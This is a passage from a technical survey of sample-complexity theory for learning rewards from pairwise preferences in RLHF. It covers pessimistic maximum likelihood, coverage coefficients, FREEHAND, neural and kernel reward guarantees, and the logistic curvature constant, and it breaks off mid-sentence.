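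Zhu and colleagues conclude that the greedy policy loses at least 0.1 in expectation for every $n$ above 1. Their proof covers only $n>500$ because it relies on the results for $a_1$ and $a_2$ being close to their expected frequencies, but that step isn't needed. Whenever the first fitted coordinate is positive, $a_1$ scores above $a_4$ and $a_2$ scores above $a_3$, so the greedy policy picks one of the two bad actions. The optimality conditions imply that, for any $n$, this coordinate is positive at least 97% of the time when $a_2$ wins. The expected loss is therefore at least 0.26.

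In this result, the informative comparison's share of the data shrinks as $n$ grows, from half at $n=2$ to a millionth at $n=1{,}000{,}000$. The result therefore doesn't show that maximum likelihood fails with unlimited data from a fixed distribution. If the share stayed at 1%, the greedy policy would eventually find the best action. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) prove in *Iterative Data Smoothing* that the MLE converges for any fixed distribution of comparisons. They argue that the shrinking share imitates data with about as many unknowns as samples and very uneven coverage.

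Language-model data look more like that, and a long tail of rarely compared responses makes the problem worse. Suppose one response has a reward of 1, ten others have a reward of 0, and annotators compare each of the ten with the good one once. The chance that at least one of the ten beats the good response is 96%.

### Coverage

Whether the greedy policy can go wrong depends on how well the data represent the policies it might choose. The most common measure of coverage is a density ratio. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, define the coverage coefficient of a policy $\pi$ as

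$$\mathcal{C}^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ wrote the compared responses. The coefficient is 1 for the reference policy itself. For a policy that always gives the same response to a prompt, it is one divided by the frequency of that response in the data.

The coefficient limits how wrong the fitted reward can be about a policy. If the two responses in each pair are independent draws from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the typical error in their reward gap is $\varepsilon$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

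$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r - r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r - r^*]\Big| \;\le\; \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal{C}^\pi - 1}{2}}.$$

Here is what that allows for one prompt with four possible responses when $\varepsilon = 0.1$:

| Policy | True reward | Share of the response in the data | $\mathcal{C}^\pi$ | Largest error relative to the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.0 | 50% | 2 | 0.07 |
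| Always B | 0.8 | 30% | 3.3 | 0.11 |
| Always C | 0 | 19.9% | 5.0 | 0.14 |
| Always D | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 2.2 |
| A 99% of the time, D 1% | 0.98 | | 2.1 | 0.07 |

If a fitted reward overestimates D, a response the comparisons cover poorly, by 2.2 and gets everything else right, its typical error in reward gaps is only 0.1. Yet the greedy policy then chooses D and loses 2 in reward. The same error hardly affects a policy that gives D once in a hundred times, so its effect depends on how often a policy gives D.

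Single-policy concentrability requires a small coefficient for only one target policy, usually the best one, whose coefficient in the table is $\mathcal{C}^\pi=2$. All-policy concentrability requires a small coefficient for every policy that the learner could output, so the largest coefficient in the table, 1,000, applies. Bounds on suboptimality typically scale as $\sqrt{\mathcal{C}/n}$, so a guarantee that needs all-policy coverage takes 500 times as many comparisons here for the same bound. Huang and colleagues note that greedy maximization does have a guarantee, but one that needs all-policy coverage.

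Early theory of offline reinforcement learning, from about 2007, mostly assumed all-policy coverage. Later work, as Chen and colleagues describe, required coverage only of the states and actions that a target policy visits. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, used the largest density ratio of the optimal policy, $C^*$, and proved a loss of order $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ for choosing among a finite set of actions after $N$ numeric reward observations. Zhu and Jiao, who co-wrote that paper, later applied the same approach to comparisons.

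With linear rewards, coverage depends on directions in feature space. Write $u_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x[\phi(x,\pi(x))] - v$ for the average features of a policy minus a fixed reference vector $v$, which can be zero for now. The linear coverage coefficient is

$$\|u_\pi\|_{(\Sigma_D+\lambda I)^{-1}} = \sqrt{u_\pi^\top(\Sigma_D+\lambda I)^{-1}u_\pi}.$$

This coefficient can be small even where the density ratio is infinite. In the bandit above, $a_4$ never appears in the data, so no density-ratio bound applies to it. But $a_4$ differs from $a_3$ by $(0,1,0)$, as $a_1$ does from $a_2$, and annotators compared $a_1$ and $a_2$ $n-1$ times. The linear coefficient of $a_4$ is therefore about 1. The coefficient also averages features over prompts before measuring coverage, so it can be small even when the data poorly cover the policy's response to some prompt.

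### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

Pessimism means judging each policy by the least favourable reward consistent with the data. Zhu and colleagues' algorithm has four steps.

1. Fit the MLE $\hat\theta$ and compute the data covariance $\Sigma_D$.
2. Form a confidence set of all parameters of length at most $B$ that lie within a distance $f$ of $\hat\theta$ in the norm $\|\cdot\|_{\Sigma_D+\lambda I}$. The radius $f$ is the error bound from Lemma 3.1, so the set contains $\theta^*$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.
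3. Give each policy its worst-case value over the set, which is
$$\hat J(\pi) = \langle\hat\theta, u_\pi\rangle - f\,\|u_\pi\|_{(\Sigma_D+\lambda I)^{-1}}.$$
4. Return the policy with the highest worst-case value.

The formula in step 3 ignores the limit $B$. This can only lower the value, and the guarantee still holds. The formula subtracts a penalty equal to the radius times the linear coverage coefficient, so a poorly covered policy needs a much higher fitted reward to be chosen.

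Theorem 3.2 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the resulting policy satisfies

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}\;\cdot\;\|u_{\pi^*}\|_{(\Sigma_D+\lambda I)^{-1}}.$$

$\pi^*$ is the only policy whose coverage appears on the right-hand side. The bound also holds if any other target policy replaces $\pi^*$ on both sides.

To prove the bound, suppose that the confidence set contains $\theta^*$, and measure every policy's true value relative to $\langle\theta^*,v\rangle$. The true value of $\hat\pi$ is at least its worst-case value, which is at least the worst-case value of $\pi^*$, because the algorithm chose $\hat\pi$ over $\pi^*$. The worst-case value of $\pi^*$ is below its true value by at most twice its own penalty. So $\hat\pi$ is worse than $\pi^*$ by at most twice the penalty of $\pi^*$, and the bound doesn't include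 the overestimation of the learned policy. For a greedy policy, the same reasoning gives the penalty of $\pi^*$ plus the penalty of $\hat\pi$, and the penalty of $\hat\pi$ can be large. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, call this inequality a folklore result and note that it holds for any optimization based on data, whatever the structure of the problem.

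In the four-action bandit with $v=0$, the penalties on $a_1$ and $a_2$ never shrink, because they depend on one comparison however large $n$ is. The penalty on $a_4$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, which gives the guarantee in Theorem 3.9 that pessimistic MLE loses at most order $1/\sqrt n$. As long as the confidence set contains $\theta^*$, the worst-case values of $a_1$ and $a_2$ are at most −0.9 and −1, while that of $a_3$ is exactly 0. The algorithm therefore picks either $a_3$, losing 0.1, or $a_4$, losing nothing. It needs well over a thousand comparisons to switch reliably to $a_4$, because a reward gap of 0.1 is hard to detect.

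Theorem 3.10 shows that no method can improve on the general rate. For rewards of bounded size, every method loses at least order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ on some problem in which the linear coverage coefficient of the best policy is at most $\Lambda$. This matches Theorem 3.2 up to constants.

The proof uses $d/3$ prompts with three responses each. For every prompt, most comparisons are between $a_2$ and $a_3$, and only a fraction $2/\Lambda^2$ are between $a_1$ and $a_3$. The true reward of $a_1$ is slightly above or slightly below that of $a_2$, but the difference is too small to detect from so few comparisons, so any method must guess which response is better for each prompt. As printed, the proof needs $n$ of order $d^3\Lambda^2$ because it keeps this difference below $1/(6d)$ to satisfy the limit on $\theta$, while the theorem requires only order $d\Lambda^2$.

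*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a related lower bound for every method that learns only from pairs sampled from the starting model, including DPO. The best rate these methods can achieve also depends on both coverage and dimension. Pessimism uses the existing data well, but it can't make up for missing comparisons.

### Why a reference vector is subtracted

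Zhu and colleagues explain the vector $v$ with one prompt and two responses, whose features are $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Their difference is $(0,1)$, so

$$\Sigma_D = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first coordinate cancels in every comparison, and choosing between the responses doesn't require its weight. But with $v=0$, the coverage coefficient of the first response is about $1/\sqrt\lambda$, or roughly 10 at $\lambda=0.01$. The suggested $\lambda$ is proportional to $1/n$, so the coverage coefficient grows as fast as the radius shrinks, and the bound doesn't improve as $n$ grows. Setting $v=(1,0)$ leaves $(0,1)$, whose coverage coefficient is at most 1.

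This problem doesn't arise with numeric ratings, which reveal the level of the reward. With comparisons, pessimism has to apply to the gap between a policy and some baseline. A policy whose average features equal $v$ has a worst-case value of 0, so the policy the algorithm returns is at least as good as that baseline whenever the confidence set contains $\theta^*$.

The choice of baseline $v$ matters more than the paper suggests. Zhu and colleagues recommend the most common feature vector in the data as a rule of thumb. In their four-action bandit, that is $\phi(a_2)$, because $a_2$ takes part in every comparison, but $a_2$ is also the worst action. With this baseline, the well-covered choices are $a_1$ and $a_2$, while $a_3$ and $a_4$ carry a penalty that never shrinks, since a single comparison can't establish at any usual confidence level that either is better than $a_2$. Pessimistic MLE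 then picks $a_1$ or $a_2$ and loses at least 1, compared with an expected loss of about 0.27 for the greedy policy.

Theorem 3.2 remains true, because the coverage coefficient of $a_4$ is now about $\sqrt n$ and the bound never falls. But pessimism succeeds in Theorem 3.9 only because $v$ is set to 0, which is the feature vector of $a_3$. If the same vector were added to the features of all four actions, the comparisons and the best action would stay the same, but $v=0$ would no longer work. The example therefore proves that good coverage of $\pi^*$ relative to a known baseline isn't enough for the greedy policy, but not that pessimism would have found the right baseline from the data.

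For language models, the natural baseline is the reference policy's average features. According to Huang and colleagues, the learned policy is then guaranteed to compete with the best well-covered policy and never be much worse than the reference policy.

### What pessimism cannot do

That guarantee is of little use if the well-covered responses are all bad. Xiao and colleagues analysed this problem for a finite set of actions with numeric rewards and a fixed number of observations of each. They compared the greedy rule with a pessimistic rule that maximizes a lower confidence bound and an optimistic rule that maximizes an upper one. All three have a worst-case loss of order $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of observations of the least observed action, and this is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. Pessimism has no advantage in the worst case because the best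 action may be the one with hardly any data.

The pessimistic and optimistic rules perform differently on particular problems. If the data cover at least one good action, the pessimistic rule finds it or one nearly as good. If the data cover all the bad actions and none of the good ones, the pessimistic rule picks a bad action, while the optimistic rule does better by picking one the data don't cover. Xiao and colleagues proved that no rule can be close to the best achievable on every problem.

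The argument for pessimism is that the situation that favours it is more common. If five of ten actions, chosen at random, have plenty of data and the others have one observation each, the bound for the pessimistic rule is better than the bound for the optimistic one at least 99.6% of the time. The argument should be even stronger in RLHF, because the compared responses usually come from a model already trained on demonstrations, so some of the common ones should be good.

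If the reference policy is very good, pessimism may be unnecessary. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that when there is one prompt and the best action makes up more than half of the data, the error from returning the most frequent action falls exponentially in $N$. They also prove that the pessimistic rule can't match the best rate for every value of $C^*$ in that setting, although it can with two or more prompts, up to logarithmic factors.

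The larger obstacle is computation. With linear rewards, the penalty has a closed formula, and $\Sigma_D$ fits easily in memory even with 4,096 features. Choosing the policy is harder because the penalty depends on features averaged over all prompts, so the best response to one prompt depends on the responses to the others. With a neural reward model, the confidence set has no simple formula. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) assumes pessimistic MLE in its theory but doesn't use it in its experiments, because the confidence set is too difficult to construct for a neural network.

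Zhu and colleagues suggest approximations, including the KL penalty that InstructGPT's developers used. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that if the KL penalty is part of the objective, maximizing the fitted reward minus the penalty works without a confidence set. For rewards between 0 and 1, the penalized optimum can't make any response more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference policy does, so the data partly cover every candidate policy. However, the sample size in their guarantee includes a factor of $(6/\beta)\,e^{2/\beta+1}$, which is about 120 at $\beta=1$ and about 80 billion at $\beta=0.1$.

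## What changes when the reward is a neural network or another general function?

A guarantee for a general reward class looks much like the one for linear rewards, except that a measure of the size of the class replaces the number of features $d$, and a ratio of errors replaces the linear coverage coefficient. Zhan and colleagues proved such a guarantee for almost any class, including neural networks. But the usual ways of bounding the size of a class of networks, which count weights or assume smoothness, give enormous numbers for a language model.

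### Counting preference models instead of features

Suppose the class contains only $M$ rewards, one of which is true. For any wrong reward, the likelihood ratio is the probability it gives to the observed choices divided by their probability under the true reward. This ratio has an expected value of 1, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds $M/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta/M$. By a union bound, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no wrong reward has a log-likelihood more than $\log(M/\delta)$ above that of the true one. For a million candidates and $\delta=0.05$, this margin is about 17, regardless of the number of comparisons.

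A linear or neural class contains infinitely many rewards, but many predict nearly the same choice probabilities. Zhan and colleagues therefore group them into brackets. An $\varepsilon$-bracket consists of a lower and an upper function whose differences on the two possible choices add up to at most $\varepsilon$ for every pair of responses. A reward belongs to the bracket if its choice probabilities always lie between the two functions. The bracketing number $\mathcal{N}(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of brackets that together contain the whole class.

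The argument above can use each bracket's upper function in place of all the rewards in the bracket. That function's values for the two choices add up to at most $1+\varepsilon$ instead of 1. With $\varepsilon=1/n$, the expected likelihood ratio over $n$ comparisons is at most $(1+1/n)^n$, which is less than $e$. The margin becomes $1+\log(\mathcal{N}(1/n)/\delta)$.

For linear rewards with features of length at most $L$ and parameters of length at most $B$, the bracketing number is easy to bound. Moving $\theta$ by $\varepsilon/(2L)$ changes a reward by at most $\varepsilon/2$ and a reward gap by at most $\varepsilon$. The logistic function has a slope of at most 1/4, so choice probabilities change by at most $\varepsilon/4$, and all parameters within that distance of a given point fit into one bracket. Covering a $d$-dimensional ball of radius $B$ takes at most $(1+4BL/\varepsilon)^d$ such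 neighbourhoods, which gives

$$\log \mathcal{N}(\varepsilon) \;\le\; d\,\log\!\Big(1+\frac{4BL}{\varepsilon}\Big).$$

With $BL=1$ and 100,000 comparisons, this is about $13d$, so the general method is worse than the direct analysis of linear rewards by a factor of about 13. The same calculation works for a network with $p$ weights if $p$ replaces $d$ and $L$ becomes a limit on how fast the reward changes with the weights.

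### FREEHAND

Zhan and colleagues state their algorithm, FREEHAND, for trajectories. A response to a prompt is a trajectory with one step. Let $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ be the distributions that generated the two responses in each comparison.

1. Fit the MLE $\hat r$ within the class $\mathcal{G}$.
2. Keep every reward in $\mathcal{G}$ whose log-likelihood is within $\zeta$ of the maximum, where $\zeta$ is a constant times $\log(\mathcal{N}(1/n)/\delta)$. Call this set $\mathcal{R}$.
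3. Give each policy its worst-case value $\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[r]\big)$, where $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is a known reference distribution.
4. Return the policy with the highest worst-case value.

The pessimistic MLE of Zhu and colleagues uses an ellipsoid around $\hat\theta$ as its confidence set. FREEHAND's set depends only on the likelihood, so it can have any shape, and the rewards don't need a convenient parameterization. Subtracting the value of $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ serves the same purpose as the vector $v$ did for linear rewards. Zhan and colleagues recommend $\mu_{\text{ref}}=\mu_1$ because the learned policy is then at least as good as the policy that generated the data whenever $\mathcal{R}$ contains $r^*$. This guarantee makes $\mu_1$ a better default than the most common feature vector.

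Coverage now depends on the reward class. Let $e_r(y,y')$ be the error that a reward $r$ makes about the gap between $y$ and $y'$, meaning the true gap minus the gap under $r$. The coefficient is

$$C_r = \max\left\{0,\ \sup_{r\in\mathcal{G}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{tar}},\,y'\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[e_r(y,y')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu_0,\,y'\sim\mu_1}\big[e_r(y,y')^2\big]}}\right\}.$$

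It measures how much a reward function can underestimate the target policy's value, relative to the reference distribution, while staying accurate on the compared pairs. If $\mu_{\text{ref}}=\mu_1$, it is at most the square root of the largest density ratio between $\pi_{\text{tar}}$ and $\mu_0$, and can be far smaller.

In an example with four responses, their shares of the data are 50%, 30%, 19.9% and 0.1%, and the target policy always gives the rarest. If the class allows every reward function, $C_r$ is about 22. If instead the reward is proportional to length, and the responses have one, two, three and four sentences, one can estimate the reward per sentence from comparisons among the common responses, and $C_r$ falls to 2.1. The required number of comparisons scales with $C_r^2$, so it falls by a factor of about 116, and the smaller bracketing number reduces it further. A richer class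 makes realizability more plausible, but it raises both $C_r$ and the bracketing number.

Theorem 1 puts $C_r$ and the bracketing number into the suboptimality bound introduced earlier. If $r^*$ belongs to $\mathcal{G}$ and all rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi_{\text{tar}})-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{c\;C_r^2\;\kappa^2\,\log(\mathcal{N}(1/n)/\delta)}{n}}.$$

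Each factor in the bound comes from a different step of the proof. The likelihood argument shows that $r^*$ is in $\mathcal{R}$ and that every reward in $\mathcal{R}$ predicts the compared choices with an average squared error of order $\log(\mathcal{N}(1/n)/\delta)/n$. The factor $\kappa$ appears because an error in a choice probability can correspond to an error up to $\kappa$ times as large in the reward gap. The coefficient $C_r$ then relates the error on the compared pairs to the error under the target policy. The bound does not depend on the coverage of the learned policy, by the same pessimism argument as for linear rewards. The lower bounds that Zhan and colleagues prove for whole trajectories show that some dependence on coverage is unavoidable.

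To recover the linear result, replace the expectation in the denominator of $C_r$ with the average over the actual dataset. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds $C_r$ by the linear coverage coefficient, with the average features of $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ as $v$. Substituting the linear bracketing number gives a sample complexity of order

$$\frac{\|u_{\pi_{\text{tar}}}\|^2_{\Sigma_D^{-1}}\;\kappa^2\;d}{\varepsilon^2},$$

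up to logarithms, which matches Zhu and colleagues.

Step 4 is computationally hard because it searches over all policies and requires finding the worst reward in $\mathcal{R}$ for each. Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the hard limit on the likelihood with a penalty, then alternating gradient steps that improve the policy with steps that make the reward less favourable. Theorem 1 does not guarantee that this finds the right policy. For a neural network, even step 1 is uncertain because training may not maximise the likelihood.

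### When the learner chooses the next comparison

The bracketing number is enough when the data distribution is fixed. But a learner that picks each pair based on earlier answers will often pick pairs on which the remaining candidates disagree, so good predictions on past pairs don't guarantee a good prediction on the next. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes explain in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) that the usual remedy is the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013.

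A new pair is $\varepsilon$-independent of earlier pairs if two rewards in the class have reward gaps that differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on the new pair, while the squared differences between their gaps on the earlier pairs sum to at most $\varepsilon^2$. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every pair is $\varepsilon'$-independent of those before it, for a single $\varepsilon' \ge \varepsilon$. Roughly, it counts how often a learner who remembers every earlier pair can still be surprised by a new one. For linear rewards it is of order $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

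A network with a single ReLU, a unit that outputs its input when positive and 0 otherwise, can already have an enormous eluder dimension. Let features be unit vectors, and let the class contain

$$r_w(x)=\max\big(0,\ \langle w,x\rangle-\tfrac12\big)$$

for every unit vector $w$. This reward is 1/2 at $x=w$ and 0 at every $x$ whose inner product with $w$ is at most 1/2. There are at least $e^{d/16}$ unit vectors whose inner products with one another are all below 1/2. A learner that tests them one at a time against a worthless response may get a long run of even choices, and each rules out only the vector it tested. With $d=4{,}096$ the eluder dimension exceeds $10^{110}$, although the logarithm of the bracketing number is only of order $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Offline learning doesn't escape the difficulty, because a fixed dataset would almost never contain the one good response, and $C_r$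 would be huge.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove a regret bound using a refined eluder dimension $d_\sigma$ that accounts for the shape of the logistic function. After $T$ comparisons, the leading term is of order $\sqrt{d_\sigma\,T\log\mathcal{N}_T}$, where $\mathcal{N}_T$ is a covering number, closely related to the bracketing number. The curvature constant multiplies only a lower-order term, which improves the dependence on $\kappa$. However, the ReLU example remains hard for any learner.

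### Convergence rates for deep networks

Two analyses assume that the true reward is smooth instead of assuming realizability, so a neural network only needs to approximate it. Smoothness $s$ means roughly that the reward has $s$ bounded derivatives. A larger network approximates the reward better but fits more noise, and the size that best balances these two effects determines the convergence rate.

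In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton fit a ReLU network to a fixed embedding of the prompt and response with $d$ coordinates. For bounded rewards, their Theorem 20 bounds the KL divergence between true and predicted choice probabilities by order

$$n^{-\frac{2s}{2s+d}},$$

up to the depth of the network and logarithms. This is the usual rate for estimating a smooth function of $d$ variables. The theorem assumes a sparse network, with about $n^{d/(2s+d)}$ nonzero weights up to logarithms, and training that comes close to the best possible fit.

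The rate slows sharply as $d$ grows. With $s=2$, halving this error takes about 11 times as many comparisons for 10 coordinates and $2^{1025}$ times as many for 4,096. For a linear reward, halving it takes only twice as many in either case.

*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) considers a fixed, finite set of actions, each with its own smooth reward as a function of the prompt, and assumes that comparisons connect the actions well. It bounds the squared reward error at order $n^{-s/(2s+d)}$, up to logarithms, which is half the exponent of the standard rate $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$. The rate is probably slower because the proof controls the largest fluctuation of the likelihood over the whole class, including rewards far from the truth.

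Luo and colleagues also study the case where people have clear preferences. Their margin condition limits the share of prompts on which the best action wins by only a narrow majority. A parameter $m$ between 0 and 1 describes the condition's strength, and larger values mean clearer preferences. They prove that the greedy policy's loss is at most of order $E^{1/(3-2m)}$, where $E$ is the squared reward error.

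This conversion is weaker than it needs to be. On any prompt, the greedy policy loses at most the sum of two reward errors, so its average loss is at most $\sqrt{2E}$ without any margin condition. Their bound gives only $E^{1/3}$ when $m=0$. Splitting prompts into those with small and large margins, as in classification theory, improves the exponent to $1/(2-m)$. For $d=10$, $s=2$ and no margin, halving the loss takes $2^{21}$ times as much data according to their theorem and $2^{14}$ times as much with the simpler argument. Clear preferences do reduce the data needed. Zhan and colleagues prove for general classes that the number of comparisons grows as $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$ if the best action always leads by a fixed amount and the data cover the alternatives.

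In simulations with 10 inputs, two actions and 16,384 training comparisons, Luo and colleagues varied the networks' width from 4 to 4,096 and their depth from 3 to 13. Loss fell and then rose as the networks grew, but a broad range of sizes came close to the minimum. Making more of the choices nearly random increased the loss, as expected. The network size given by the theorem is impractical, since for this amount of data and $s=1$ the network would need about 43,000 layers, each 45,600 units wide.

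### Is the right order enough?

Sun, Shen and Ton argue that a reward model used to pick the best of several responses only has to rank them correctly, a property they call order consistency. It doesn't need to recover the gaps between their rewards, so any increasing transformation of the true reward would work. A developer could therefore train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison, without including the rival response in the input, and use the classifier's log-odds as the score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response with a higher reward is more likely to beat a randomly drawn rival, so with enough data this score ranks the responses to each prompt correctly.

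Their Proposition 9 is meant to show that a model that agrees with annotators will also agree with the true order, but its guarantee is very weak. If the model disagrees with annotators on a share $q$ of pairs, the proposition guarantees the correct order on at most $1-4\sqrt q$ of all pairs, before a further deduction for annotators' mistakes. At 95% agreement, that is 11%. A direct calculation supports their claim much better. Suppose annotators pick the better response 80% of the time on every pair, and the model agrees with 75% of their new choices. The model then has the right order on about 92% of pairs, because $0.8\times0.92+0.2\times0.08$ is about 0.75.

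Order consistency is enough for best-of-N sampling but not for fine-tuning with a KL penalty. Doubling every reward preserves the order, but it changes the fine-tuned policy exactly as halving $\beta$ would.

### A bound on the weights themselves

In *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) bound the error in a network's weights. They assume that the reward's first and second derivatives with respect to its $p$ weights are bounded, that the second derivatives change at a bounded rate, and that some setting of the weights gives the true reward. They replace each feature difference $z_i$ with the gradient of the reward gap with respect to the weights, and build the matrix $\Sigma$ from these gradients.

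If the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ is positive and the permitted weights are small enough, the error in the norm $\|\cdot\|_\Sigma$ is of order $\kappa\sqrt{p/n}$ once $n is large enough. An earlier extension of the linear analysis by Zhu and colleagues left an error for nonlinear rewards that didn't vanish even with unlimited data. A second theorem uses $\Sigma$ evaluated at the fitted weights instead of the unknown true ones, so a developer who knows the limits on the derivatives could compute the bound and choose new comparisons that raise the smallest eigenvalue.

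Theorem 1 of Zhan and colleagues also applies to a class with $p$ weights and bounded gradients, because the covering argument used for linear rewards shows that the logarithm of its bracketing number is of order $p\log n$. Chen and colleagues present their result as free of restrictions on the complexity of the class, but the restriction in Zhan and colleagues' theorem does not exclude this class.

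The eigenvalue condition is much more demanding. It requires at least as many comparisons as weights, and in many networks no amount of data can satisfy it. For example, doubling the query weights in a transformer's attention head and halving its key weights leaves every output the same. The gradients for every possible comparison are zero along the direction of this rescaling, so the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ is exactly 0. The paper's test used a reward with 84 weights for a simulated running robot. After 100 initial comparisons, adding 50 random ones raised accuracy from 73% to 77%, while adding 50 chosen with the eigenvalue rule raised it to 96%.

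### Kernels

A kernel function measures how similar two inputs are. Kernel methods build the reward from similarities to other inputs and limit the norm of the result, which amounts to a linear model with possibly infinitely many fixed features. The maximum information gain $\gamma_T$, the most that $T$ observations can reveal about the reward, replaces $d$. Ben Yahmed and colleagues list earlier regret bounds of order $(\gamma_T T)^{3/4}$ and $\gamma_T\kappa^2\sqrt T$, and a later method that removes the factor $\kappa^2$. Their 2026 analysis also covers kernel rewards without adding a dependence on $\kappa$ through the eluder dimension.

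*Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) extends the kernel assumption to problems with $H$ steps, where both the rewards and the transitions between states must fit the kernel. Reward gaps can range from $-H$ to $H$, so $\kappa$ is about 22,000 when $H = 10$.

Kernel methods still struggle when the reward has many inputs. For the common Gaussian kernel with $d$ inputs, $\gamma_T$ grows like $(\log T)^{d+1}$, which is manageable for three inputs but too large to be useful for thousands. A very wide network can behave like a kernel method, because training barely changes its weights and the reward stays nearly linear in them. Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite a 2025 regret bound of order $\kappa\tilde d\sqrt T$ for such networks, where $\tilde d$ is an effective dimension.

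### Pretrained transformers

Of the guarantees above, only FREEHAND's allows for a pretrained transformer whose features change along with the reward.

| Guarantee | Rate | Does it cover a transformer with all weights trained? |
|---|---|---|
| FREEHAND, any class with a finite bracketing number | Loss of order $C_r\kappa\sqrt{\log\mathcal{N}/n}$ | Yes, if the true reward is in the class and the optimization succeeds |
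| Sparse ReLU network, smooth reward | KL divergence of order $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$ | No, the embedding is fixed |
| Deep ReLU network, finite set of actions | Squared reward error of order $n^{-s/(2s+d)}$ | No, wrong architecture, and the same actions must recur |
| Smooth parametric reward | Weight error of order $\kappa\sqrt{p/n}$ | No, the smallest eigenvalue is 0 |
| Kernel reward | Regret of order $\gamma_T\sqrt T$, ignoring $\kappa$ | No, the kernel fixes the features |

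Even FREEHAND's bound is of little use if one estimates the bracketing number from the number of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, this estimate puts $\log\mathcal{N}$ in the billions or more, and with 100,000 comparisons the bound is far larger than any possible loss. The true bracketing number could be much smaller, because it counts different predictions rather than different weights, and fine-tuning may reach only a narrow set of functions near the pretrained model. A guarantee based on this narrower set would require defining it before seeing the comparisons, bounding its size, and showing that it contains the true reward.

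## Why do the bounds grow so fast with the size of the rewards?

When one response is much better than another, nearly everyone prefers it, so further comparisons reveal little about how much better it is. The number of comparisons needed to measure a reward gap therefore grows exponentially with the size of the gap, and the usual proofs give bounds that square this exponential factor. But choosing a good policy doesn't require measuring large gaps if annotators compare good responses with each other.

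### What one pair costs

Differentiating the logistic function gives

$$\sigma'(z) = \frac{e^{-z}}{(1+e^{-z})^2} = \sigma(z)\big(1-\sigma(z)\big) = p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the preference probability at gap $z$. The curvature constant $\kappa$ is one divided by this slope at the largest possible gap, and the guarantees for linear and general rewards both require a number of comparisons proportional to $\kappa^2$.

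| Reward gap | Preference probability | Slope | 1/slope | 1/slope² | Comparisons of one pair for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 5.1 | 26 | 20 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 9.5 | 91 | 38 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 150 | 23,000 | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 22,000 | 490 million | 88,000 |

The last column grows with 1/slope, not its square. If annotators compare the same pair $n$ times, the share of wins $\hat p$ has variance $p(1-p)/n$. The estimated gap is $\log(\hat p/(1-\hat p))$, which changes $1/(p(1-p))$ times as fast as $\hat p$, so for large $n$ its variance is about

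$$\left(\frac{1}{p(1-p)}\right)^2\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{n} = \frac{1}{n\,p(1-p)}.$$

A flat curve magnifies errors in $\hat p$, but choices in the flat region are also less noisy, and the lower noise cancels one of the two factors. The other factor is inherent because at a gap of 10 the worse response wins about once in 22,000 comparisons. No estimator can distinguish a gap of 10 from a gap of 12 until the worse response has won a few times.

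The proof by Zhu and colleagues loses the cancellation because it combines the smallest slope with the largest possible noise variance, 1/4. No comparison has both unless every gap is zero. For one pair with a gap of 10, this step alone overstates the number of comparisons needed by a factor of about 5,500. Proofs for general reward classes similarly bound the squared error in choice probabilities and then divide by the smallest squared slope.

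### Using the slope where the data are

Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, made the same criticism of earlier work on logistic bandits, a related problem. In this problem, a learner repeatedly picks an action with features $x$ and observes success or failure, with success probability $\sigma(\langle\theta^*,x\rangle)$. Here $\kappa$ is one divided by the smallest slope of $\sigma$ over the possible actions and parameters. If users click on 0.1% of the links they see, $\kappa$ is already about 1,000.

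Their remedy uses a property called self-concordance. The second derivative of the logistic function is $\sigma'(1-2\sigma)$, so $|\sigma''|\le\sigma'$, and the logarithm of the slope changes by at most 1 when the gap changes by 1. *Learning What to Recommend* (2026) lists the resulting inequalities, including

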